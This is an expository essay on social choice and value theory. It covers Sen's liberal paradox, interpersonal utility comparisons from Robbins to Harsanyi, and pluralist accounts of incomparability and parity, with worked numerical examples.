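Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that the same conflict arises between expert authority and unanimity. In their example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The first half say that emissions exceed the threshold but deny that this would cause warming. The second half say that exceeding the threshold would cause warming but deny that emissions exceed it. If the committee defers to its experts on each question, it must conclude that there will be global warming, which every member rejects. Dietrich and List prove a general theorem about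 such conflicts and derive Sen's result from it.

Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights and unanimity can conflict even if a theory of rights allows people to describe the same events differently. Some people had hoped that allowing this would make the paradox disappear.

### Must rights enter the ranking?

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, replied in 1974 that rights limit what other people may do rather than rank states of society, and that any collective choice must stay within those limits. Lewd's right to read means that nobody may stop him, not that a world in which he reads is better than one in which nobody does. According to the economist Kotaro Suzumura, several later theories built on Nozick's remark by modelling rights as the moves open to players in a game.

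This fits how people usually think about liberty. It also helps with a problem that Gibbard found for more extensive rights, which can produce a cycle even without the unanimity condition. Suppose Ana wants her bedroom walls to match Ben's in colour, while Ben wants his to differ from hers. Each may paint their own walls white or yellow. If both have white walls, Ben's right ranks changing his to yellow above leaving them white. Ana's right then favours changing hers to yellow, Ben's favours changing his back to white, and Ana's favours changing hers back too, which returns them to the start. But Ana and Ben can each choose a colour and accept the result, so nobody needs to rank the four colour schemes.

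Under Nozick's reply, the outcome can still go against a unanimous preference. If Prude declines the book, Lewd will read it, although they both prefer that Prude read it. Nozick can accept this because he doesn't think society should choose who reads the book. But rights don't determine which outcome is best, and a ranking that respects unanimity will put the outcome of free choice below the one in which Prude reads the book.

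### Waiving a right

Gibbard's own answer was that people may give up a right when exercising it would leave them worse off. If Prude insists on "nobody reads it" over "Prude reads it", Lewd can use his right to replace "nobody reads it" with "Lewd reads it". Prude likes that least of all, so he is better off waiving his right. Lewd's right and unanimity then give an ordering from best to worst: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's version of liberty as consistent with unanimity and unrestricted domain.

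In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's retelling, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd and Prude agree that Prude alone will read the book, which makes this solution look natural. It seems odd to call the result illiberal if both freely chose it. People often waive rights, for example when they sign a confidentiality agreement.

But the resulting ordering is Lewd's ranking, and Prude ends up reading a book he would rather leave alone. He also has a reason to break the agreement, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would prefer to close it. Someone would have to watch him read to make sure he kept his word. Enforcing such agreements would interfere in the part of life that the right was meant to protect. The case for waiving the right is much stronger when people make an agreement and keep it willingly than when a rule infers from their rankings that they would.

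### Ignoring preferences about other people's lives

Another response is to keep the rights and discount meddlesome preferences. If the rule counts only what each person wants for himself, Lewd wants to read the book and Prude does not. The rule ignores their shared preference that Prude read it rather than Lewd, because for both of them that preference depends on wishes about the other's reading. Lewd therefore reads the book, and there is no cycle. Sen took his theorem to count against unanimity as a universal principle, since a unanimous preference may rest on motives that deserve no weight.

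The critics Hillinger and Lapham made the opposite proposal. They kept the preferences about other people's lives and restricted liberty to actions that don't affect anyone else's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called the resulting liberalism an "empty box". If a person is free to do only what nobody objects to, liberty adds nothing to what unanimity already requires. It could not protect a minority's right to read a book or wear a dress when everyone else disapproves, which is when people most need protection.

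Sen is right about this, but discounting preferences also causes problems. Suppose a woman and her younger brother would both enjoy a concert, but there is only one ticket and they both prefer that he have it. Under a rule that ignores what she wants for him, they would both count as wanting the ticket, which creates a conflict where there was none. As in Arrow's comparison of factory smoke with distant heathenism, the rankings don't distinguish her generosity from Lewd's meddling.

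## Utilitarians: comparable strengths of preference give an ordering

Rankings don't show how strongly people hold their preferences. Lewd and Prude would rank the options the same way whether Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude was a passing whim and Prude dreaded the book, or the reverse. Utilitarians want collective decisions to reflect these differences in strength. Adding up strengths of preference, or levels of welfare, avoids cycles but requires comparing them between people. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could support such a comparison.

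### Robbins on satisfaction in different minds

Robbins (1932) was attacking a popular argument for moving money from the rich to the poor:

1. The more income a person has, the less they value an extra pound.
2. So a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does.
3. So moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, as long as it doesn't reduce production much.

Robbins accepted the first step, which compares one person's valuations at different incomes, but denied that it implies the second, which compares two people.

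Two observers who disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another can ask him or watch what he chooses. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because both men may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. We could not prove this claim false, even if we found it hateful.

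Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he firmly believed that modern societies which assume otherwise are unstable. He only denied that the assumption was a scientific finding. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he wrote that his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod had very slender practical implications. He also thought that proving a change would increase total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to make it.

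The caste example is less convincing than it looks. If two people behave alike, have similar bodies and react alike to gains and losses, we have no reason to suppose a hidden tenfold difference in their satisfaction. If we demanded proof that no such difference exists, then by the same standard we couldn't show that other people feel pain at all. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He may guess wrong, but the question is still meaningful. However, a utilitarian sum requires numbers, and we can know that one friend would enjoy the concert more without knowing how much more.

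### How Arrow excluded comparisons

Arrow assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics. His aggregation rules therefore take only people's rankings as input. If two groups have the same rankings, a rule must give them the same result, even if people in one group are nearly indifferent and people in the other care strongly.

His independence condition has the same effect. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, separates it from a weaker condition:

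- Arrow's version: the collective ranking of A and C stays the same if each person's *order* of A and C stays the same.
- Weaker version: it stays the same if each person's *welfare* under A and under C stays the same.

If a rule must handle every possible profile, Arrow's version is equivalent to the weaker version plus a ban on using any information except each person's ranking. The complaints about spoilers and second-rate copies of B support only the weaker version, since they give no reason to ignore how much people care about A and B themselves. A utilitarian sum satisfies the weaker version because the totals for A and C depend only on people's welfare under A and C.

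### Sen's classification

In 1970 Sen replaced the profile of rankings with a profile of numbers, which give each person's welfare under each option. He then classified aggregation rules by how much of the information in the numbers they may use. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes every temperature reading but not which of two rises in temperature is larger. Sen similarly asked which changes to the welfare numbers must leave the collective ranking as it was. Baccelli sets out four of the main cases:

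| What the rule may use | Changes that must not affect the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Any change that keeps each person's order, made separately for each | Borda count |
| Each person's strengths of preference, without comparing people | Multiplying one person's numbers by a positive amount, or adding a constant to them | Adding scores after giving everyone the same range |
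| Levels of welfare, compared between people | Any order-preserving change made identically for everyone | Worst-off-first rule |
| Differences in welfare, compared between people | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount, and adding a separate constant for each person | Utilitarian sum |

A worst-off-first rule, also called maximin, ranks options by the welfare of whoever is worst off under each. It requires us to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. A utilitarian sum requires us to compare people's gains and losses. We can do this without knowing who is worse off, because adding five to all of one person's numbers raises every total by five and leaves the order the same. Harsanyi thought that most everyday comparisons, such as the one about the concert ticket, are of gains and losses.

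Sen also proved that Arrow's impossibility remains if a rule may use each person's strengths of preference but may not compare those strengths between people. Suppose someone's numbers are 1 for A and 0.9 for B. If we multiply them by ten and subtract nine, they become 1 and 0. A rule that looks only at A and B, and must give the same result after such a change of scale, has to treat slight and strong preferences alike. It can then use only each person's order, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

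### The three-person cycle with numbers

Here are Condorcet's three rankings again, this time with utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Person 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The numbers can come from choices between gambles, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. A choice between A and B would show only which of them person 1 prefers. But if she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B lies nine tenths of the way from C to A on her scale.

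The totals give the ordering B, C, A. But the gambles tell us nothing about how person 1's scale compares with person 3's, so we can triple all of person 3's numbers without misrepresenting any choice she would make:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Person 3, tripled | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Now the ordering is C, B, A. C overtakes B once we multiply person 3's numbers by more than 1.7. If we instead multiply only person 1's numbers by ten, A comes first, with 10.1 to B's 10. Every choice of scale gives an ordering, and any of the three options can come first depending on the scale. If the group knows only that person 3's multiplier lies between 0.5 and 1.5, B is sure to come first, but A and C remain unranked relative to each other. Approximate comparisons may therefore give only a partial ordering. Pivato (2010),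 in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models such comparisons as an incomplete ranking.

The worst-off-first rule depends on how well off people are compared with each other. Suppose persons 2 and 3 are rich, and we add two to all of their numbers. Every total rises by four, so the utilitarian ordering is still B, C, A. But person 1 is now the worst off under every option, so the worst-off-first rule gives her ranking, A, B, C.

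### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* offered a reason to add people's utilities rather than combine them in some other way, which neither Robbins nor Sen's classification gives. He began by conceding that the older, naive idea of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities had not withstood criticism.

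His argument concerns lotteries, which give each option with some probability. A person satisfies expected utility theory if she ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighting each option's utility by its probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises of the theorem as follows:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory.
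- The overall, or social, ranking of lotteries satisfies it too.
- Unanimity: if lottery *p* is at least as good as *q* for everyone, then *p* is at least as good overall. If *p* is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

Harsanyi proved that the social utility *W* must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

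*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), where all the weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ can be positive.

The proof goes roughly like this:

1. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for each person, everyone is indifferent between them. By unanimity, society is indifferent too. So the social utility of a lottery depends only on the list of individual expected utilities.
2. Take any two lotteries and toss a fair coin to decide between them. Each person's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two lotteries. Because society also satisfies expected utility theory, its utility for the coin toss is halfway as well.
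3. The same holds for a coin with any bias. So whenever the list of individual utilities moves some fraction of the way from one list to another, social utility moves the same fraction of the way. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this.
4. If a change benefits one person and leaves everyone else indifferent, unanimity makes it an improvement, so that person's weight must be positive.

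Critics have questioned whether society should satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose Ana and Ben need the same kidney equally badly, and it would be equally good to give it to either of them. By the second premise, tossing a coin for it can't be better than giving it to Ana. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. A utilitarian can reply that unfair treatment is something that happens to Ben, so it should count as part of the outcome. But the outcomes then include how people made the decision, and we learn less from the theorem about how to rank outcomes described in the ordinary way.

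Harsanyi's premises also don't determine each person's weight. In the three-person case, the ordering is B, C, A when everyone has a weight of one, and C, B, A when person 3 has a weight of three. Both orderings satisfy all the premises. Greaves accepts the criticism that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

According to Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi's results concern a single profile of individual preferences. This explains how his theorem can be consistent with Arrow's. For each profile, some set of weights gives an ordering, but the premises don't determine which weights a group should use, or how it should choose new ones when its members' preferences change.

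### Equal ranges and equal variance

One way to fix the weights is to scale each person's utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then add them. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. The original utilities in the three-person case already have equal ranges, so B comes first.

Giving everyone's preferences the same range treats people as if they had the same amount at stake. Suppose a council is choosing where to build a road. For Ana the worst route means losing her house, and for Ben it means a slightly longer drive. With equal ranges, the difference between the best and worst route is 1 for both of them. That may be a fair way to share influence, much like giving everyone one vote, but it is a poor measure of what each person stands to gain or lose.

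Equal ranges also violate independence, even in its weaker version. Suppose the three people are considering a fourth option, D, which scores 0 for all of them. The ordering is B, C, A, D. Person 3 then learns something about D that puts it as far below B for her as B is below C. Rescaling her numbers to run from 0 to 1 gives 1 for C, 0.55 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for D. The new totals are 2.4 for B, 1.55 for A, 1.2 for C and 0 for D, so A has overtaken C even though nobody has changed their mind about A or C and nobody wants D.

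Blackorby and Bossert think the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem is to use richer information about welfare, including comparisons between people. Other social choice theorists would rather give up Arrow's independence condition, and they point out that the Borda count and relative utilitarianism work without assuming that welfare is comparable. Baccelli argues that this contrast is misleading. On person 1's own scale, B lies 90% of the way from her worst option to her best, and on person 2's scale, C lies 20% of the way. We can compare those percentages without assuming anything about how the two people's units are related. Relative utilitarianism uses D, or whichever option is worst, to make a comparison that the independence condition would forbid.

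A different proposal is to give everyone's numbers the same variance, which measures how far they typically lie from that person's average. In the three-person case this again gives B, C, A. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose there are four options. Ana wants A and is indifferent between the other three, while Ben likes B and C equally and dislikes A and D equally:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
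| Ana, equal ranges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, equal ranges | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, variance of 1 | 2.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, variance of 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With equal ranges, A, B and C tie. With equal variance, A wins, because all but one of Ana's numbers are close together and the method stretches them further. It isn't clear why a person who singles out one option should get more influence over it. Equal variance also depends on the list of options, so options like D cause the same problem.

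Multiplying people's welfare instead of adding it would avoid comparing units. If we triple person 3's numbers, we triple every option's product, so the order can't change. Baccelli points out that rules of this kind meet all of Arrow's other conditions, including the weaker form of independence, without assuming that people are comparable. But they need a true zero on each person's scale, with every option above it, so the group has to decide where each person's zero lies. Suppose all the utilities in the three-person case are one point higher. The products are then B 3.8, C 2.4 and A 2.2. If person 1's utilities are then all lowered by the same amount, so that C leaves her only 0.01 above zero, the products become B 1.82, A 1.11 and C 0.02. A has overtaken C, although the gaps on her scale haven't changed.

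### Harsanyi's imagined exchange of places

Harsanyi wanted to set the scale for comparing people's preferences by finding out how well off people really are. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. If her preferences satisfy expected utility theory, she will rank societies by the average utility of their members, which gives everyone the same weight. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own position in society, but he thought they would choose the rule that puts the worst off first.

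The observer can't just imagine herself with another person's income and home, because she might hate what that person enjoys. She has to imagine having his tastes and character too. In his own account of such comparisons, Harsanyi expressed this with the formula

*U*ᵢ(*A*) = *V*(*A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ),

where *A*ᵢ is person *i*'s position in situation *A* and *R*ᵢ lists the psychological traits that their genes, education and experience have given them. The function *V* represents the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone. To compare person 1 under A with person 3 under C, the observer puts each one's position and traits into *V*.

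Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about *V* and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He also thought some comparisons might be impossible. For example, if some people claim to love an esoteric form of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may never find out whether they greatly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

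This partly answers Robbins. Doctors compare patients' pain roughly but usefully by considering injuries, behaviour and what they know about how bodies work. But to discover *V* for people whose traits differ, we would need an independent measure of their satisfaction, and Robbins argued that we have none. Two well-informed observers could imagine the same exchange of places and disagree about whether it would be better to be person 1 under A or person 3 under C. Harsanyi's method is therefore more reliable for hunger and illness, which affect most people in similar ways, than for liberty and equality, where differences in character account for much of the disagreement.

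### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Sen and Weymark objected that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare. Person 3's utility of 0.1 for A means that she would trade A for a gamble that gives her more than a 10% chance of C and otherwise B. She might do that because A is hardly better for her than B. Or she might just enjoy taking risks, and A might give her three tenths of the welfare difference between B and C. Replacing 0.1 with 0.3 raises A's total from 1.1 to 1.3, which puts A ahead of C. Arrow and Rawls had similar doubts, and thought that people's attitudes to gambling had no moral significance.

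Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, puts the objection in terms of measurement. He and Sen took von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to be ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion needs cardinal utility. If none of a person's utilities is negative, squaring them all preserves the ranking of options. The average of the squared utilities may no longer rank gambles correctly, but Sen and Weymark saw no reason why a measure of welfare had to rank gambles by its average.

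Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen called one of Harsanyi's theorems "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it gives a way to write a ranking down without showing that the ranking is utilitarian. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's objection without much scrutiny, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

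Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" had a precise enough meaning for him to get it wrong. In her example, people packing cubic boxes of different sizes all know what it means for one box to be bigger than another. But "twice as big" could mean twice as wide or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "twice the gain in welfare" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to make it precise, and then ask whether utilitarianism, understood that way, was true.

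Her argument works well against the charge that Harsanyi confused two different quantities, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a group should follow the sum. A critic can choose another precise scale, perhaps one based on how intensely people feel, and say that its total is what matters. The critic would then rank some policies differently from Harsanyi and would have to reject one of his premises. So it is better to look for the disagreement in those premises than in the word "welfare".

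### Unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs

The economist Philippe Mongin had a different objection, which concerns the unanimity premise. People can agree about what to do because their factual beliefs conflict, and he called such agreement spurious unanimity. Suppose Ana and Ben are in a legal dispute and can either settle or go to court. Compared with a settlement, the winner in court gains one point of welfare and the loser, who has to pay the costs, loses two. Each is 90% sure of winning:

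| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana wins | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Ben wins | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Ana and Ben each expect to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points from going to court. They both prefer court, so unanimity ranks it above a settlement. But whoever wins, their total will be a point lower than if they had settled. They can't both be right about their chances, and anyone who used any single probability that Ana wins to assess both their prospects would rank the settlement first.

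Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their empirical beliefs don't deserve the same deference. This seems right, since Ana is the authority on how much she would mind losing but not on how likely she is to lose.

Harsanyi's theorem still holds if unanimity is required only for lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as the spin of a fair roulette wheel. But governments rarely choose between such lotteries, and people disagree about the effects of most policies. Mongin proved in 1995 that if people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, society can't respect every unanimous preference and also satisfy expected utility theory with its own probabilities, unless it follows a single person. A utilitarian who gives up the full unanimity condition can still add up Ana's and Ben's utilities, but she has to get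 the probabilities from something other than their preferences, such as records of how similar cases turned out.

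## Pluralists: some values can be ranked and others cannot

Pluralists think there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality and friendship, which aren't all forms of one underlying good, and that only some of the conflicts between them have an answer. Some pairs of options would therefore stay unranked even if we knew everything. Utilitarians may also have to leave some pairs unranked if a group doesn't know exactly how to weigh its members against each other, but they can attribute this to missing information.

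The best-known pluralist is Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he rejected the old belief that all genuine values must fit together in the end. He thought a society may be right to give up some liberty to make people more equal. But the society still loses that liberty, and Berlin thought people were confused if they said it had gained another kind of liberty instead.

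Pluralists can accept that different values are sometimes comparable. For example, a reform that gives half the population the vote and adds a minute to everyone's tax return is an improvement, although equality and convenience are different values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, whether we can compare two things also depends on the respect in which we compare them. An act that promotes liberty is clearly better at increasing liberty than one that promotes equality, even if we cannot say which is better overall.

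The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people capable of companionship believe that companionship and money are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He rejected the view that companionship is worth more because it would mean that anyone who gave up companionship for money was acting against reason, and he didn't think they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Chang objected that Raz's account seems to make incommensurability relative to the social conventions a person takes part in.

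### The small-improvement argument

Raz had another example that relies less on convention. Someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. It is tempting to say that they are equally good, but there is an argument against this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
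3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers the sceptic who says that one career is better or the two are equal, and we just can't tell which. In her example, a woman tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it isn't clear what she could be missing.

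The sceptic might accept this for drinks but not for careers, so Chang gives a general version that doesn't depend on our judgment of any particular pair. The legal career is worse than the musical one if the lawyer's salary is low enough, and better if the salary is high enough. Suppose that one extra dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because fifty cents more would then make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so one extra dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

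### Parity

Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls this fourth relation, in addition to better, worse and equally good, being "on a par". Most philosophers assume that two things can't be compared if none of the first three relations holds.

Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that, by the small-improvement argument, neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Imagine a long line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks such a small change can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So we can go back up the line one sculptor at a time and conclude that Mozart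 is comparable with Michelangelo too.

Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. That paradox arises because "heap" is vague, but Chang suggests that "comparable" isn't, since things don't seem to be more or less comparable. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson argues that this defence fails and that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with".

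Whether Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, as Chang argues, or incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so the ranking is not a complete ordering. The dispute matters more for choice, because Chang thinks people can be justified in choosing between two options only if the options are comparable.

### Is the comparison only vague?

The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks there are no such gaps among options, only vague comparisons. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from purple to pure red. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and purple is definitely less red. For some colours in between, there is no definite answer to whether they are redder than the orange.

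He analyses vagueness in terms of "sharpenings", ways of making a vague word precise. A claim is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening. On this view, every sharpening of "better" makes the legal career better than the musical one, worse, or equally good, but the ranking differs between sharpenings. The small-improvement argument then fails at the first step, because it isn't definitely true that neither career is better.

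Broome used to rely on what he called the collapsing principle. It says that if it is definitely false that X is better than Y, but not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to take his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So it is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle would make France definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

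Chang replies that people settle vague cases differently from hard comparisons. If Herbert is borderline bald and we have to list him as bald or not bald, we may as well toss a coin. If we have to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin toss would be the wrong way to decide, and two people who gave different answers would have something to argue about. She thinks this holds even for trivial questions, such as which of two china patterns is prettier, so the difference can't just be that more is at stake.

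Her point is a reason not to treat "better" exactly like "bald", but "better" could still be vague and also leave some values unranked. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a formal model that allows both.

### What everyone agrees on

Groups can also end up with an incomplete ranking because their members disagree. The unanimity ranking puts X above Y if X is at least as good as Y for everyone and better for someone. People who, like Arrow, reject comparisons of welfare between people can use it. But it leaves two options unranked whenever one person is better off with the first and another is better off with the second, so it ranks nothing in Condorcet's three-person case.

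Chang doesn't count these gaps as parity. Suppose Ana's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 9 under one policy, while Ana's is 9 and Ben's is 10 under a second. If unanimity is our only way to compare the policies, they are incomparable. If we raise Ana's 9 to 10, the second policy gives both of them 10 and ranks above the first. A small change has made two incomparable policies comparable, which Chang thinks can't happen when we are balancing different considerations. We aren't doing that here, because under unanimity we can't weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss.

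The exact wording of the unanimity condition matters if people's own rankings have gaps. Many philosophers say that X is better overall if it is better for someone and *not worse* for anyone else. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out that this version leads to cycles. To see how, suppose that for both Ana and Ben a legal and a musical career are incommensurable, and a small bonus doesn't change that. There are four ways to arrange their careers:

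| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Law with a bonus | Music |
| Option 2 | Law | Law with a bonus |
| Option 3 | Music with a bonus | Law |
| Option 4 | Music | Music with a bonus |

Option 1 is better than option 2 for Ana and not worse for Ben. Option 2 is better than option 3 for Ben and not worse for Ana. In the same way, option 3 ranks above option 4, and option 4 above option 1, which completes a cycle. Requiring "at least as good" instead of "not worse" avoids the cycle, because a musical career isn't at least as good as a legal one here.

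### Sen's partial comparability

The unanimity ranking leaves some options unranked even when it seems obvious which is better. Sen gave the example of Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. If we can't compare people's welfare at all, we can't say that the fire made the Romans worse off in total, because Nero gained. But a rough comparison of Nero's pleasure with everyone else's suffering is enough to say that it did.

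Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none. His alternative allows a range of weights for each person and ranks X above Y only if X has the higher weighted total under every admissible combination of weights. This ranking is transitive because each combination gives an ordering. If X is above Y and Y is above Z under every combination, then X is also above Z under every combination.

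In the three-person cycle, persons 1, 2 and 3 had utilities of 1, 0 and 0.1 for A, 0.9, 1 and 0 for B, and 0, 0.2 and 1 for C. If their weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the totals are:

- A: *w*₁ + 0.1*w*₃
- B: 0.9*w*₁ + *w*₂
- C: 0.2*w*₂ + *w*₃

Suppose each person's weight can be anywhere from 1 to 2. We find the smallest possible lead of one option over another by giving a weight of 1 to those who prefer the first and 2 to those who prefer the second. We find the largest possible lead by swapping these weights.

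| | Difference in totals | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | *w*₂ − 0.1*w*₁ − 0.1*w*₃ | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8 |
| B minus C | 0.9*w*₁ + 0.8*w*₂ − *w*₃ | 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 = −0.3 | 1.8 + 1.6 − 1 = 2.4 |
| A minus C | *w*₁ − 0.2*w*₂ − 0.9*w*₃ | 1 − 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.2 | 2 − 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.9 |

B ranks above A under every weighting, even though two of the three people prefer A, because they prefer it only slightly and person 2 strongly prefers B. C is unranked against both A and B because it scores above each under some weightings and below it under others.

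We have to compare the options under the same weights. A's total can be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 and B's from 1.9 to 3.8. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show that B always has the higher total when both options are given the same weights. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity either.

How much the group can rank depends on how far apart the weights may be:

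| Largest weight allowed, if the smallest is 1 | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.1 | B, then C, then A |
| Between 1.1 and 1.7 | B above both, A and C unranked |
| Between 1.7 and 5 | B above A, C unranked against both |
| More than 5 | Nothing ranked |

So partial comparability covers everything between a complete utilitarian ordering and the unanimity ranking. It has the same form as Broome's account of vagueness, because each weighting is one way of making "better for the group" precise. But someone has to choose the range of weights, and people who disagree about the weights may also disagree about the range. Person 3, who wants C, has a reason to argue for a wide range, since a limit of 1.5 would put B above C.

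### Choosing without a best option

A partial ordering can't contain a cycle, but it may leave the group without a best option. In the worked example, no option is at least as good as both of the others. Sen argued that a choice doesn't require a best option. An option is *maximal* if no available option is better. B and C are both maximal here, but A is not, because B is better than A. In *Reason and Justice*, a revised version of a 2016 lecture, Sen denies that reasoning remains unfinished until we have found the best option.

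A partial ordering of a finite list of options always has at least one maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. To find such an option, we can start anywhere on the list and keep moving to a better option. Transitivity prevents us from returning to an option we have left, so we must eventually stop, whereas in a majority cycle we would keep going forever.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people often have to choose before they have finished judging their options. The familiar example is Buridan's ass, which stood between two bales of hay and starved because it had no reason to prefer either. Both bales were better than starving, so eating either would have been sensible.

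This is a good answer to the objection that incomplete rankings leave people unable to choose, but it is less helpful to whoever loses from the choice. Person 3's utility is 0 under B and 1 under C, while the other two would lose most of what they have if the group moved from B to C. If the group picks B, it can tell person 3 that C was not better, but it could have said the same of B to the others if it had picked C.

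### One choice after another

Choosing maximal options can also go wrong over time. Suppose the group must choose between B and C, and takes C, which is not worse than B. Later it gets the chance to exchange C for A, and does so because A is not worse than C. It now has A, although it could have had B, which is better than A under every weighting.

Broome illustrates the same problem with a version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story about a student in occupied France. The student can stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to join the Free French in Britain. On the first day he turns down a fairly safe route and stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Neither decision looks wrong on its own, but he ends up with an option definitely worse than one he turned down.

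One reply is that people normally stick to their decisions. Broome thinks it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it, but the student may reconsider and still leave. Chang's view suggests another reply, that the student can give himself a new reason to stay the next day by committing himself to his mother. But people who drift into a decision without committing themselves have no such reason.

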